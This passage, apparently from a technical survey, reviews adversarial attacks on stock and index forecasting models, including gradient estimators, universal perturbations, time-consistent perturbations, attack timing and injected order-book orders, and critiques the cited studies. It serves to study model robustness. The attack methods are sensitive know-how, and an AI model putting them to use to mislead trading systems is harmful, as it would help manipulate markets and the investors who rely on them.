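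- a high probability of a fall, such as 90% for the class "decline"
- a narrow predicted distribution, with little spread between the possible outcomes
- a large predicted fall
- a precise estimate of the forecast's mean, when the user has to calculate that mean from random samples

The invented forecasts below show how these can differ. Each forecast is a normal distribution over an index's next return, and the user estimates its mean by drawing samples. The intervals are calculated as if the samples had exactly the listed mean and standard deviation.

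| Forecast | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability of a fall | Samples | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight lean | −0.1% | 1% | 54% | 10,000 | −0.12% to −0.08% |
| Small, likely fall | −0.1% | 0.05% | 98% | 10,000 | −0.101% to −0.099% |
| Narrow, no direction | 0% | 0.05% | 50% | 10,000 | −0.001% to +0.001% |
| Large fall, wide range | −3% | 6% | 69% | 10,000 | −3.12% to −2.88% |
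| Large fall, few samples | −3% | 2% | 93% | 4 | −6.2% to +0.2% |

In the slight lean, the mean is precisely estimated and clearly below zero, yet the model gives a rise a 46% chance. Shrinking the standard deviation to 0.05% raises the probability of a fall to 98%, but the expected loss is still only 0.1%. In the last row, the model gives a fall a 93% chance, but a user who draws four samples can't tell whether the mean is negative. Drawing more samples would let the user tell, without changing the model's forecast.

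A classifier with the classes "increase" and "decline" outputs only a probability, so 99% for "decline" is compatible with a fall of 0.01% or 10%.

For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the probability of a fall is Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An attacker can raise this probability by lowering m, or by reducing s if m is negative. If m is +0.03%, cutting s from 1% to 0.1% instead lowers the probability from 49% to 38%.

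In the six-price example from the previous section, raising the probability of a fall to a high level is much harder than changing the sign of the forecast. The attack lowered the forecast from +0.05% to −0.04%. If the next return has a standard deviation of 0.2% and the attack doesn't change it, the probability of a fall rises from 40% to 58%. For a 90% probability, the mean would have to drop to −0.26%. That requires a budget of 0.34% per price, six times what is needed to bring the forecast to zero.

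### Attacks on the width, and whether the width means anything

An attacker can also target the model's stated uncertainty. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes an "overconfidence attack", which looks for the perturbation within the budget that minimises the model's uncertainty measure, whether or not the prediction is correct. The paper develops it for classifiers and for image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. In forecasting, the additive attack in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* instead maximises the squared distance between the new and the original mean at chosen future steps. This objective doesn't specify whether the mean rises or falls, or how wide the distribution becomes.

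A narrow forecast distribution is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that outcomes fall inside it as often as its stated probabilities imply. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five large pretrained forecasting models on unattacked data and found them neither systematically overconfident nor underconfident. On five of the six datasets, the share of outcomes below a predicted quantile typically differed from the stated share by about 5 percentage points or less. The datasets cover reviews, shopping, glucose levels, heart rates, crime and patents, so the result may not hold for markets.

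*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports similar average errors for its better models, but 80% intervals from a model called Sundial contain only 40% of outcomes. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in the averages. When the small version of Moirai predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. Case studies across models and datasets showed the same tendency for forecasts to be too extreme in both directions. If index forecasters share this tendency, their probabilities are least reliable when they predict a steep decline.

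How easily an attacker can manipulate a forecast distribution depends on how the model produces it. Some models output quantiles, so an attacker can compute an ordinary gradient for the gap between the 10% and 90% quantiles. A model that predicts one step at a time has to draw random samples to get beyond the first step, and ordinary gradients don't work through that sampling.

### The gradient of an average over random futures

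Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) introduced the first attack on forecasters of this kind in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*. Their stock forecaster is a small recurrent network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the next day's return. To forecast further ahead, it draws a random return from that distribution, treats it as the actual return, and predicts the following day. Repeating this for ten days gives one possible future. The user generates thousands of futures and averages the quantity of interest, such as the ten-day return, across them.

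The attacker needs to know how the average responds to every input price, but there is no usable formula for the average because each day's distribution depends on the random draws before it.

Changing a price slightly and generating new futures doesn't work well, because random variation can hide the effect of the change. If ten-day returns have a standard deviation of 8% and the attacker averages 10,000 of them, two such averages typically differ by about 0.11 percentage points through chance alone. A price change that moves the true mean by 0.001 percentage points has an effect about a hundred times smaller than that. Applying the chain rule directly also fails, because the program stores each drawn return as a number with no record of how it depends on the input.

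The score-function estimator gets around this by leaving the futures as they are and computing how the perturbation changes their probabilities. Let q(y | x + δ) be the probability density of a future y given the perturbed input, and let χ(y) be the quantity of interest. Because ∇q = q · ∇log q, the gradient of the average is itself an average, which the attacker can estimate from L sampled futures:

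∇E[χ(y)] ≈ (1/L) · Σ χ(yˡ) · ∇log q(yˡ | x + δ).

A perturbation lowers the mean return if it makes losing future paths more likely and winning ones less likely. The method works even if χ has no derivative, but it is noisy because it ignores how the return along each path depends on the input.

The reparametrisation estimator uses that dependence. It writes each day's return as

yᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢ · ηᵢ,

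where μᵢ and σᵢ are the network's outputs and ηᵢ is a standard normal random number. The program draws all the ηᵢ first and holds them fixed while it computes the gradient. Every future then becomes a smooth function of the input prices, and the chain rule runs through all ten days. With g(δ, η) as the future that results from perturbation δ and random numbers η, the estimate is

∇E[χ(y)] ≈ (1/L) · Σ ∇χ(g(δ, ηˡ)).

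The two estimates differ in noise even in a simple case with ten independent daily returns, each with mean zero and the same standard deviation. The derivative of their expected total with respect to the first day's mean is exactly 1. Reparametrisation gives 1 for every sample. The score-function estimate is also 1 on average, but with 50 samples its typical error is 0.47. In a real network the later days depend on the earlier ones, so reparametrisation has some noise too.

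Dang-Nhu and colleagues took both techniques from other fields, mainly simulation and the training of generative models. The reparametrisation above suits normal distributions and others defined by a location and a scale, such as the Laplace and logistic. Mixtures of distributions need more work.

The reparametrisation estimator also works directly for the predicted size of a fall, but not for its probability. The probability is an average that counts each future as one if it ends lower and zero if it doesn't. A tiny change in the input leaves nearly all of these values unchanged, so the reparametrisation gradient is zero. An attacker could use the score function instead, or replace the ones and zeros with a smooth curve.

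With a gradient available, the rest resembles the iterative methods already described. The attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · (distance between the estimated mean and the target),

where c sets the trade-off between a small perturbation and an accurate hit. Dang-Nhu and colleagues ran 1,000 steps for each of nine values of c, from 0.01 to a million, with 50 sampled futures per gradient estimate. They then kept the best result within the budget. Attacking one model over a full test year took about 24 hours on a single graphics card.

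### "Sell" signals on S&P 500 stocks

The forecaster took 241 consecutive daily prices of an S&P 500 stock as input and predicted the next ten. Dang-Nhu and colleagues trained it on three years of data and tested it on the fourth, for each test year from 1993 to 2000. They chose the 1990s because earlier work had found exceptionally high trading returns in that decade. The models therefore probably had more to learn from than a forecaster trained on recent data would.

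The norm of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared relative price changes, where a relative change is the change divided by the original price. A norm of 0.016 corresponds to changing one price by 1.6%, ten prices by 0.51% each or a hundred prices by 0.16% each. At a norm of 0.1, the attacker could change all 241 prices by 0.64% each, about thirty times the 0.02% that Nehemya and colleagues allowed.

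The experimenters sorted each forecast into one of three classes. They estimated the mean ten-day return from about 10,000 sampled future paths and calculated a 95% confidence interval for it. If the whole interval lay above a threshold τ, the class was "buy". If it lay entirely below τ, the class was "sell". Otherwise, it was "uncertain". For the sell attack, they took every stock in the "buy" or "uncertain" class and set a target mean return 3 percentage points below τ. For the buy attack, they did the reverse.

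At a norm of 0.1, the attack succeeded in 16% more cases with reparametrisation than with the score function. When the model instead forecast the fifth day given an assumed price for the tenth, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time at the same norm. The paper calls the success rates in the two settings very similar. The first successes appeared at norms of around 0.01. The experiment compares two ways of computing the gradient but doesn't include random perturbations of the same size as a control. Some forecasts that began as "uncertain" might have become "sell" after almost any disturbance.

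The confidence interval in this rule measures how precisely the mean is estimated, not how widely the predicted returns vary. If the model's ten-day returns are again normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8%, the interval from 10,000 samples extends 0.16 points on either side of the mean. A stock with a mean 0.2 points below τ therefore counts as "sell", although the model gives it only a 51% chance of ending below τ. Even when the attack moves the mean to its target, 3 points below τ, that chance is only 65%.

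Dang-Nhu and colleagues set the threshold τ to the average return that the stocks actually earned, rather than to zero, so that "buy" and "sell" would be roughly balanced. In a rising market τ is positive. If τ is +1%, a predicted return of +0.5% is classed as "sell" even though it is a rise. A "confident sell" in this experiment is a precisely estimated forecast of below-average performance.

The same attack also damaged a trading strategy that bought the ten stocks with the highest predicted returns and sold the ten with the lowest. Without an attack, the strategy earned 0.96% over ten days on average, and a perturbation norm of 0.016 was enough to turn this into a loss. But the attack calculated each stock's target from its actual future return, which a real attacker would not know, and pushed forecasts down for stocks that would later do well and up for those that would do badly. The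 sell attack does not need this information, so it is the more realistic test, though it concerns single stocks rather than an index.

### Six pretrained forecasters

The networks in these experiments are small and trained on market data. Zhang and colleagues attacked six models closer to what a firm might download today: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. All six were pretrained on large collections of time series, and their developers share them publicly, so an attacker could also use them as surrogates. In the versions tested, the first three output a single path, so an attack could change only the size or shape of the predicted move. The other three output distributions.

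The targets included the flips and drifts described in the previous section. The flips multiply every predicted value by −1, and the drifts in the published results tilt the forecast upwards.

The attacker could alter a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the 128 input values, by default the most recent ones. Each change was capped at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the variance of the input. For a series rescaled to have a variance of 1, the cap is between a quarter of a standard deviation and a whole one. If an index's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% before rescaling, the largest settings would let the attacker change every daily return by up to one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues call these perturbations "minimal", but that description would be hard to justify for market data.

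The table gives the average share of the distance to the target that each attack closed. A score of 1 means the forecast reached the target, 0 means it got no closer, and a negative score means it ended up further away. The table uses the weaker of the two drifts tested. PGD uses the model's gradient, while SimBA needs only its outputs.

| Model | Flip, PGD | Drift, PGD | Flip, SimBA | Drift, SimBA |
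|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.578 | 0.775 | 0.418 | 0.634 |
| TimeMoE | 0.225 | 0.145 | 0.416 | 0.538 |
| UniTS | 0.447 | −0.172 | 0.137 | −0.100 |
| Moirai | 0.475 | 0.604 | 0.178 | 0.294 |
| Chronos | – | – | 0.055 | 0.023 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | – | 0.365 | 0.484 |

The attacks are weaker than their flip scores suggest, because a score of 0.5 means only that the forecast was flattened to zero, halfway to its mirror image. Only TimesFM under PGD has a score above 0.5. If all steps moved in proportion, a predicted rise of 1% would shrink to 0.05% at Moirai's score of 0.475 and become a fall of 0.16% for TimesFM under PGD. These scores are averages over sixteen budgets and all the datasets, so some individual attacks did much better.

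A negative score means the search did worse than leaving the input unchanged, which would score zero, so it doesn't show that the model is robust. Negative scores were most common with targets that altered only part of the forecast. When the target changed only the last quarter of the forecast, PGD scored 0.294 against TimesFM and 0.013 against Moirai, but it left UniTS's forecast about seven times as far from the target as it had started.

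A forecast is usually most sensitive to the last inputs before it, so an attacker can generally shift it more by changing the latest prices than by changing old ones. Zhang and colleagues found that Moirai was also sensitive to inputs at fixed positions, possibly because it processes its input in blocks.

### Which designs held up

UniTS was the hardest model to disrupt overall. In attacks that aimed only to increase its error, PGD raised the error by 6% to 146%, depending on the dataset, and SimBA raised it by at most 23%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this resistance to pretraining on several tasks at once. TimeMoE looked strong only against PGD. Chronos was among the harder targets for SimBA, which raised its error by 5% to 111%, but the study didn't test it with a gradient attack. The six models differ in architecture, size, training data and output, so the study can't show which feature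 caused any of these differences in robustness.

Larger versions of a model were generally more vulnerable to PGD, but vulnerability to SimBA showed no clear pattern with size. TimesFM was consistently among the most accurate models on clean data, yet PGD increased its error more than any other model's on every dataset.

*TS-Fault* (2026) found a similar combination without any attacker. It tested 21 forecasters on data with structural faults, some of which disrupt a series' usual rhythm or the way several series move together. TimesFM had the second-lowest squared error on clean data, but TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai had the three highest errors on faulty data. *TS-Fault* attributes this to the models' heavy reliance on patterns learned in pretraining, which leaves them unable to recover when those patterns break. Chronos did fairly well against SimBA but very badly on the faulty data, so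 resistance to one kind of disturbance is weak evidence of resistance to another.

The eight datasets in the study by Zhang and colleagues cover road traffic, computer operations, electricity use, transformers, retail sales, weather, solar power and births, and none is financial. All come from the benchmark in *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), which has seven domains. The study used six and left out the economics and finance domain, which contains 69% of the benchmark's series.

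Its numbers are unlikely to apply unchanged to markets. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) reports that some pretrained models, used without further training, rank financial returns competitively but predict their size poorly, and that performance varies widely between models and test settings. The measure of damage is also a problem. Zhang and colleagues divide the increase in error by the error on clean data, and they suggest that long-range forecasts may look less vulnerable because their clean error is already large. This problem is extreme for return forecasts. Suppose an index moves up or down by 0.3% with equal probability, and an attack changes the forecast from +0.03% to −0.07%. The average error is 0.3 percentage points both before and after the attack, so the attack would score zero even though it reversed the forecast.

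## Perturbations that must work on prices not yet seen

The attacks described so far start from a complete input window. In the six-price example, the attacker saw all six prices before computing the gradient and changing every price, including the oldest. Someone tampering with a live price feed can't do this, because the forecaster already has the first five prices when the sixth arrives. The attacker must decide how much to change each price without knowing the ones that follow.

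Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, state this restriction formally and give trading systems as an example. The change at time t may depend only on data the attacker has already seen and had time to process:

r_t = g(x₁, …, x_{t−d−1}),

where d is the delay. An attacker who acts early can still change most of the window but knows little about it. Waiting brings more information but leaves fewer values to change.

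They measured how much an attack weakens when it can't see future input, using a system that recognises spoken commands. Their attacker plays five noise bursts, each a hundredth of a second long, during a one-second recording. With the whole recording known in advance, well-timed bursts changed the recognised word in up to 90.5% of cases. When a network chose the moments while the person was still speaking, the success rate was at most 43.5%. Most of that drop may have come from how poorly the network copied the full-view attack it was trained to imitate, rather than from the missing future input. The network's timing was off by 0.114 seconds on average in live use, and still off by 0.109 seconds when it had the entire recording.

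### Two windows that share four days

A second problem is that forecasting models use sliding windows. A model that reads five daily prices and makes a new forecast every day uses each price in five forecasts, in a different position each time.

Take the linear model from the six-price example and drop its oldest return, so that it reads five prices:

forecast = −0.10r₁ + 0.10r₂ − 0.05r₃ + 0.15r₄

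The attacker may again change each price by up to 0.1%. The table shows which changes lower Friday's forecast the most and which lower the following Monday's forecast the most.

| Day | Sensitivity of Friday's forecast | Best change | Sensitivity of Monday's forecast | Best change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.10 | −0.1% | – | – |
| Tuesday | −0.20 | +0.1% | +0.10 | −0.1% |
| Wednesday | +0.15 | −0.1% | −0.20 | +0.1% |
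| Thursday | −0.20 | +0.1% | +0.15 | −0.1% |
| Friday | +0.15 | −0.1% | −0.20 | +0.1% |
| Next Monday | – | – | +0.15 | −0.1% |

Each set of changes lowers its own forecast by 0.08 percentage points. But the two sets conflict on all four shared days. Tuesday's price, for example, would have to be both 0.1% too high and 0.1% too low. If the attacker makes the changes for Friday's forecast and they stay in the record, Monday's forecast rises by 0.05 points, even when the attacker uses the new Monday price to push it down.

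In this example the perturbation changes sign every day, so moving the window by one day reverses every sign, and the two windows require opposite changes to every price they share. Smoother perturbations conflict less. Su and colleagues point out that attacks on forecasters generally compute each window's perturbation separately and therefore assign contradictory values to the same moment. An attacker who controls the feed could in principle send a new version of Tuesday's price every day, but a firm that kept yesterday's data would see that the price had changed.

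### A perturbation prepared in advance

If the model is linear, the attacker can find the best perturbation before the window begins, because the gradient is the same for all prices. This perturbation lowers every forecast by the same amount, but the attacker doesn't know whether that will be enough to bring a particular forecast below zero.

A universal perturbation extends this idea to networks whose gradient does change with the input. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation v, within a set size limit, that changes an image classifier's label for most images. They built it from 10,000 images. With changes of at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, it altered the labels of 78% to 94% of new images, depending on the network.

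Changing every label is the wrong goal for a forecaster with two classes, since one fixed perturbation would have to raise some forecasts and lower others. In a linear model that is impossible. Nehemya and colleagues therefore chose a target class y and asked for a perturbation that brings as many inputs as possible to it. Let X be a set of past windows and S(X, v) the share of them for which f(x + v) = y. They look for a v with

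S(X, v) > δ and ‖v‖₂ ≤ ε,

where δ is the success rate the attacker wants. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take a batch B of past windows. If S(B, v) is below δ, find the smallest extra change r that brings S(B, v + r) above it.
3. Replace v with v + r. If the result is larger than the budget, shrink it by multiplying it by ε/‖v + r‖₂.
4. Go on to the next batch, and keep passing through the data until S(X, v) reaches δ.

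In Nehemya and colleagues' published code, X consists of 120 windows from three trading days, processed in batches of eight. The code approximates the smallest r with ten small steps of the sign method, which change prices only at the minutes with the largest gradients. It stops when the model predicts the target for 95% of the windows, or after 20 passes. The attacker computes v before the attack and then only has to add it to the incoming prices.

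### How well it worked on S&P 500 stocks

The three forecasters were a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a recurrent network, and each read the 25 one-minute records described earlier. The attack changed only the closing prices. The changes averaged 0.02%, but some were larger, since the code allows any single price to change by up to 0.075%.

Nehemya and colleagues built a perturbation for each network and each of five stocks (Google, Amazon, BlackRock, IBM and Apple) to make the network forecast an increase, then tested it on the following six trading weeks. Averaged over those weeks, every network forecast an increase on more than 92% of the altered inputs, compared with 51% to 52% of the unaltered ones. Random noise changed this share by at most 2 points on average, but by almost 8 points in single weeks. In a second test on fifteen stocks in three price ranges, success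 rates were between 89.6% and 93.9%.

The code also contains the weekly results. Each range in this table covers the three networks.

| Week | "Increase" with the attack | "Increase" on clean data | Forecasts flipped by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 52–55% | 22–26% |
| 2 | 97–98% | 46–52% | 23–25% |
| 3 | 97% | 51–54% | 15–18% |
| 4 | 96–97% | 48–50% | 14–16% |
| 5 | 78–81% | 48–50% | 7–11% |
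| 6 | 86–89% | 56–57% | 7–10% |

Nehemya and colleagues describe their data as balanced between rises and falls, and about half of the clean forecasts were already "increase". The perturbation raised that share to 92%, so it converted about five in six of the remaining forecasts, which is still a strong result for changes this small.

The dip in week 5 covers 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply several times. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that it is hard to make a model predict a rise from falling prices, but their weekly figures point to a different cause. Prices may have moved more from minute to minute, so that a perturbation of fixed size had less effect. The clean forecasts that week were still "increase" about half the time, so the falling prices can't have pushed the networks overwhelmingly towards "decrease". Random noise, which favours neither direction, also flipped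 far fewer forecasts than in the week before. If larger price moves were the cause, a perturbation aimed at "decrease" would also have lost strength that week, despite the falling market.

The attack may well work equally well downwards, but the results don't show this because they contain no separate success rate for "decrease". The code computes perturbations for both directions and averages their success, but the weekly figures most likely describe "increase" alone, as the paper says. If they were averages, the clean rate would be exactly 50% every week, since every forecast is either "increase" or "decrease". Instead, it varies from 46% to 57%.

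### Why the forecasters looked so accurate

The code also explains the surprisingly high accuracy of these models, about 66% to 68%. They predict whether the average price over the next five minutes will be higher than the average over the last five, rather than whether the price will rise from its latest value. If a stock has climbed during the last five minutes, its latest price is already above the average for that period, so the next average will probably be higher too, even if the price moves at random from then on.

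This effect is large enough to account for the whole result. Suppose that one-minute price changes are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The slope of the trend over the last five minutes then has a correlation of 0.53 with the outcome, so a rule that predicts "increase" whenever the slope is positive has an accuracy of ½ + arcsin(0.53)/π, or 68%. The networks receive this slope as an input, so they could have reached their reported accuracy without any ability to forecast the market. A trader couldn't profit from that accuracy, because nobody can buy at the average price of the last five minutes.

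Relying on the latest slope may also explain why one perturbation works on nearly every input. If the networks rely mainly on that slope, slightly lowering the earlier prices in the last five minutes and raising the later ones would push almost any forecast towards "increase". A forecaster that depended on subtler patterns might not have such a simple weak point. Nehemya and colleagues found that the perturbations also worked on the two networks they were not built for, and all three networks take the same slopes as input.

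### The same minute, changed in different ways

The universal perturbation, v, can be applied to prices the attacker hasn't seen, but the code rescales it using the average price over all six test weeks, which a real attacker couldn't know yet. Rescaling with the latest price instead would work almost as well.

Overlapping windows are a bigger problem. The code draws 40 test windows from each trading day and adds the same 25-minute pattern to every one. That adds up to 1,000 altered minutes, but the trading day has only 390, so many minutes must have received several different changes. No single altered price feed could have produced all of these inputs.

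An attacker with a live feed could instead repeat the pattern every 25 minutes. A window that starts when the pattern does would look just like the ones in the experiment. But if a system makes a forecast every five minutes, four out of five windows would start partway through the pattern and contain the end of one copy followed by the beginning of the next. The 92% success rate doesn't apply to those forecasts.

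### One change for each moment

In February 2026, Su and colleagues tackled the overlap directly. Their method computes a time-consistent perturbation, with one change p_t for each moment t that stays the same in every window. To find it, they add up what all the affected forecasts require. For each window i that contains moment t, they compute the gradient of that window's loss with respect to the value at t, and then sum:

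g_t = Σᵢ ∂L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) / ∂v_t.

Here v_t is the original value at t, δᵢ is the part of the perturbation that falls in window i, and yᵢ is the true outcome for that window. The rest is the iterative sign method with momentum, run for ten steps.

To lower the forecasts from both five-day windows, the attacker adds the two sensitivities for each day, which gives +0.10, −0.10, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 and +0.15 from the first Monday to the second. The best time-consistent perturbation therefore lowers both Monday prices by 0.1% and raises the four prices in between by 0.1%. Friday's forecast falls by 0.02 points and Monday's by 0.03. Without the constraint, each would fall by 0.08, so the constraint removes more than two thirds of the effect. It also removes the zigzag, and Su and colleagues likewise observe that their perturbations look smoother than those from other methods.

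Requiring the perturbation to be time-consistent weakens the attack more as the series gets longer. A day in the middle of a long series occupies each of the five positions once, so its total sensitivity is 0.10 − 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.20 + 0.15 = 0. The total is zero for any linear model that reads log returns, because raising all prices by the same percentage leaves the returns unchanged. Apart from small effects at the two ends of the series, a time-consistent perturbation therefore cannot lower the average forecast of such a model. It can lower some forecasts only by raising others. For example, continuing the zigzag indefinitely lowers every second forecast by 0.08 points and raises the ones in between by the same amount.

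The cancellation is less complete in Su and colleagues' experiments, because networks aren't linear and because the attack tries to increase the forecast error, which can mean pushing some forecasts up and others down. The researchers attacked four forecasting networks on data from electricity transformers, electricity consumption and road traffic. The networks read 96 values and predicted the next 96, and the attack could change each value by up to 10%. When the attacker had full knowledge of the networks, the attack raised the average squared error by 10.9% on the transformer data, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on traffic.

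The best of eight existing attacks reached 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1% under the same constraint. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the experimenters made the older attacks time-consistent by randomly choosing one of the conflicting values for each moment, which breaks up patterns meant to work together.

A more informative test removed the constraint from the older attacks. On the traffic data, against a network called TimesNet, six of the eight then raised the error by between 86% and 105%. The time-consistent attack raised it by 15.5%, only about 15% to 18% as much. Without the constraint, PGD raised the error by 60%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients had almost no effect. These figures come from one network and one dataset, so they don't show how much the constraint would weaken attacks on stock prices. But they suggest that experiments that attack each window separately,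 as most of those on market data do, can greatly overstate what an attacker could do to a continuous price record.

The method also uses future data. The change at moment t depends on every window containing t, and the last of these begins at t. With 96 inputs and 96 forecast steps, the calculation uses true values from as many as 191 steps later. It is a reasonable way to measure how vulnerable a forecaster is to a consistent change in its historical data, but nobody could carry it out on a live feed. Nehemya and colleagues' perturbation needs no future prices, but it changes the same price by different amounts in different windows.

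### Choosing when to act

An attacker who can't lower every forecast may do better to concentrate on a few. Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021) studied this choice in *Online Adversarial Attacks* for data that arrive one item at a time, and they mention financial markets as an example. Their attacker can attack at most k of n items and must decide on each before seeing the next.

This is a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and has to accept or reject each one on the spot. Their algorithm first watches part of the stream without acting and records the k most promising items. It then attacks any new item that beats the weakest on the list, updating the list as it goes, until it has used up its attempts. For two attempts in a long stream, they prove that this achieves on average at least 42.7% of the value an attacker could get by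 picking the best two items in hindsight. For four attempts, the figure is 47.7%.

The proof requires the items to arrive in random order. Markets violate this assumption because calm and turbulent periods cluster, so an attacker who watched a calm week would be misled about the next one. The experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show how much this matters.

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, April 2026) applies selective timing to forecasting. It assumes an attacker who knows the forecaster completely but has only a limited buffer of recent data. The forecaster is a convolutional network that predicts the next value. A second component predicts a range for that value and uses held-out data to correct the range so that it contains the true value as often as intended.

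The width of this range determines when to attack. The attacker attacks at time t if the width W_t ≥ T_t. The threshold T_t is taken from the most recent widths, so it adjusts as conditions change. For an attack rate of 10%, it is the value that 90% of those widths fall below. Each attack uses the sign method or one of two iterative versions of it.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues tested this on minute-by-minute electricity use, with over two million measurements from one household and about 500,000 from each of 25 houses in Texas. They compared it with an attack that ignored the range but was applied about equally often. For the single household, with a budget of 5% of the data's range, the iterative sign method produced an error of 0.280 at the selected minutes, against 0.129 for the comparison attack. At a budget of 15%, the errors were much closer, at 0.310 and 0.287. The largest ratio between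 the two attacks' errors in any test was 2.42, in the data from the 25 houses.

Much of this advantage may come from the way the study measures error. It counts only the attacked minutes, and the attack selects minutes with *wide* predicted ranges. A wide range means the forecaster is uncertain, although the paper describes these as moments of high confidence. Forecasts are usually worse at such times even without an attack. If the normal error were 0.20 at the selected minutes and 0.10 elsewhere, an attack that did nothing would appear twice as damaging as one spread evenly over time. To separate the effect of the attack from the effect of selecting these minutes, we would need the error on the same minutes without an attack, which the published results don't include.

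The timing rule doesn't remove the earlier problems either. When the width is below the threshold, the forecaster receives clean input, so a value altered for one forecast can return to its original value for the next, even though the two windows share most of their data.

Wide ranges would also be a questionable guide for an attacker who wants an index forecaster to predict a decline. They tend to occur in turbulent periods, and a fixed perturbation had the least effect in the two most turbulent weeks of Nehemya and colleagues' data. Forecasts just above zero would be easier targets, but the attacker could recognise them only after most of the window had arrived, when few prices were left to alter.

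## Which inputs can be changed, and at what cost

An attacker who has found the right moment still needs a way to get changed values into the forecaster. In most experiments so far, researchers edited numbers in a stored dataset. Hofweber and colleagues call such an adversarial example unrealised, because nothing in the world corresponds to the altered data. An example is realised if someone changes the world itself, so that accurate data about it fool the model. They illustrate this with a 2016 face recognition experiment in which a male researcher wore glasses with a computed pattern of coloured spots. The camera recorded him accurately, but the software identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich.

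An attacker could tamper with one investment firm's data feed so that it shows an index at 4,995 when the index is at 5,000. The firm's forecaster may then predict a decline. The example is unrealised because the index never stood at 4,995. Other firms still see the correct value, and this firm could discover the tampering by comparing its feed with another. The attacker has to break into a system but doesn't have to trade.

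An attacker can instead change prices by placing real orders on an exchange. If the orders are large enough to move a price, the new price is genuine and every forecaster that uses it receives the same altered input, so comparing data feeds would not reveal the manipulation. But the attacker needs money to move the price, and other traders can respond. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* presents its perturbations as this kind of manipulation, in which a trader moves a stock's price only by buying and selling, and describes anticipating other traders' reactions as the core of it. However, its experiment edits past prices and leaves out those reactions, so its examples have not been produced by real trades either.

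A misleading post that a text model reads is harder to classify. Someone published it, so the model receives accurate data about what people are posting, even if the post is false, and the example counts as realised under the general definition. Similarly, a news feed can work correctly and still deliver a manipulated headline, a case covered in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models. But a post changes no price or order until somebody trades because of it, so for market data it is clearer to keep "realised" for actual prices and orders.

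### Orders added to old order books

Of the market studies, the one by Goldblum and colleagues comes closest to an attack carried out in a real market, because their attacker could only add orders, as any trader can. They inserted simulated orders into Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019, using snapshots taken every hundredth of a second during the first hour of each trading day. The attacker could add shares at the ten best buying and ten best selling prices, but couldn't change anyone else's orders.

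The forecasters see each snapshot only as a size-weighted average,

A = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ,

where pᵢ is one of the 20 prices and sᵢ is the number of shares that traders want to buy or sell at that price. If the book holds S shares in total, an order for n more shares at price p changes the average by

n(p − A) / (S + n).

However large the order, the average stays between the lowest and the highest of the 20 prices.

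The simulation keeps an added order on the book until a trade takes place at that price, then counts it as filled and removes it. One early order can therefore affect later snapshots too, altering thousands of the model's 6,000 inputs. Gradients can pass through this process, so the attacker can calculate how each possible order would change the forecast.

The attack raises the model's loss in up to 200 steps, stopping early if the forecast becomes wrong or the orders would cost more than $100,000 in total. This capital limit replaces the norm limit used in most other attacks. The attack rounds fractional order sizes to whole shares.

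In the table, "linear" is a model that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, MLP is a network of fully connected layers, and LSTM is a recurrent network that reads the series step by step. The attack targets only correct forecasts, so the fall in accuracy gives the share of them that it overturned.

| Stock | Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, random orders | Accuracy, computed orders | Correct forecasts overturned | Average capital |
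|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | 52% | $26,808 |
| Ford | MLP | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | 80% | $24,055 |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.4% | 37.3% | 21.8% | 40% | $10,340 |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.4% | 35.0% | 19.5% | 46% | $34,513 |
| General Electric | MLP | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | 73% | $23,853 |
| General Electric | LSTM | 35.7% | 33.0% | 20.6% | 42% | $12,580 |
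| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | 15% | $53,805 |
| Nvidia | MLP | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | 23% | $49,556 |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | 4% | $5,327 |

The random orders are a weaker control than their budget of over $2 million suggests. With three classes, accuracy would still be about a third, close to where it started, even if the orders scrambled every forecast. The comparison shows that random orders can't push accuracy down to 7%, but they may still change the forecasts.

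The MLPs were the easiest to fool on all three stocks, although they were more accurate than the linear models on clean data. The LSTMs seemed more robust, but Goldblum and colleagues suspect that this was only because the LSTMs' gradients were a poor guide for the attack. Perturbations built on the other models later fooled the LSTM more often than they fooled any other network, which supports this explanation.

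### Whole shares

The attack on Nvidia barely impaired the LSTM but overturned nearly a quarter of the MLP's correct forecasts. Goldblum and colleagues write that they were "almost unable to impair models on Nvidia", which fits only the LSTM. The effect was still much smaller than on Ford, and they attribute the difference to the size of the steps in which an attacker can change the input.

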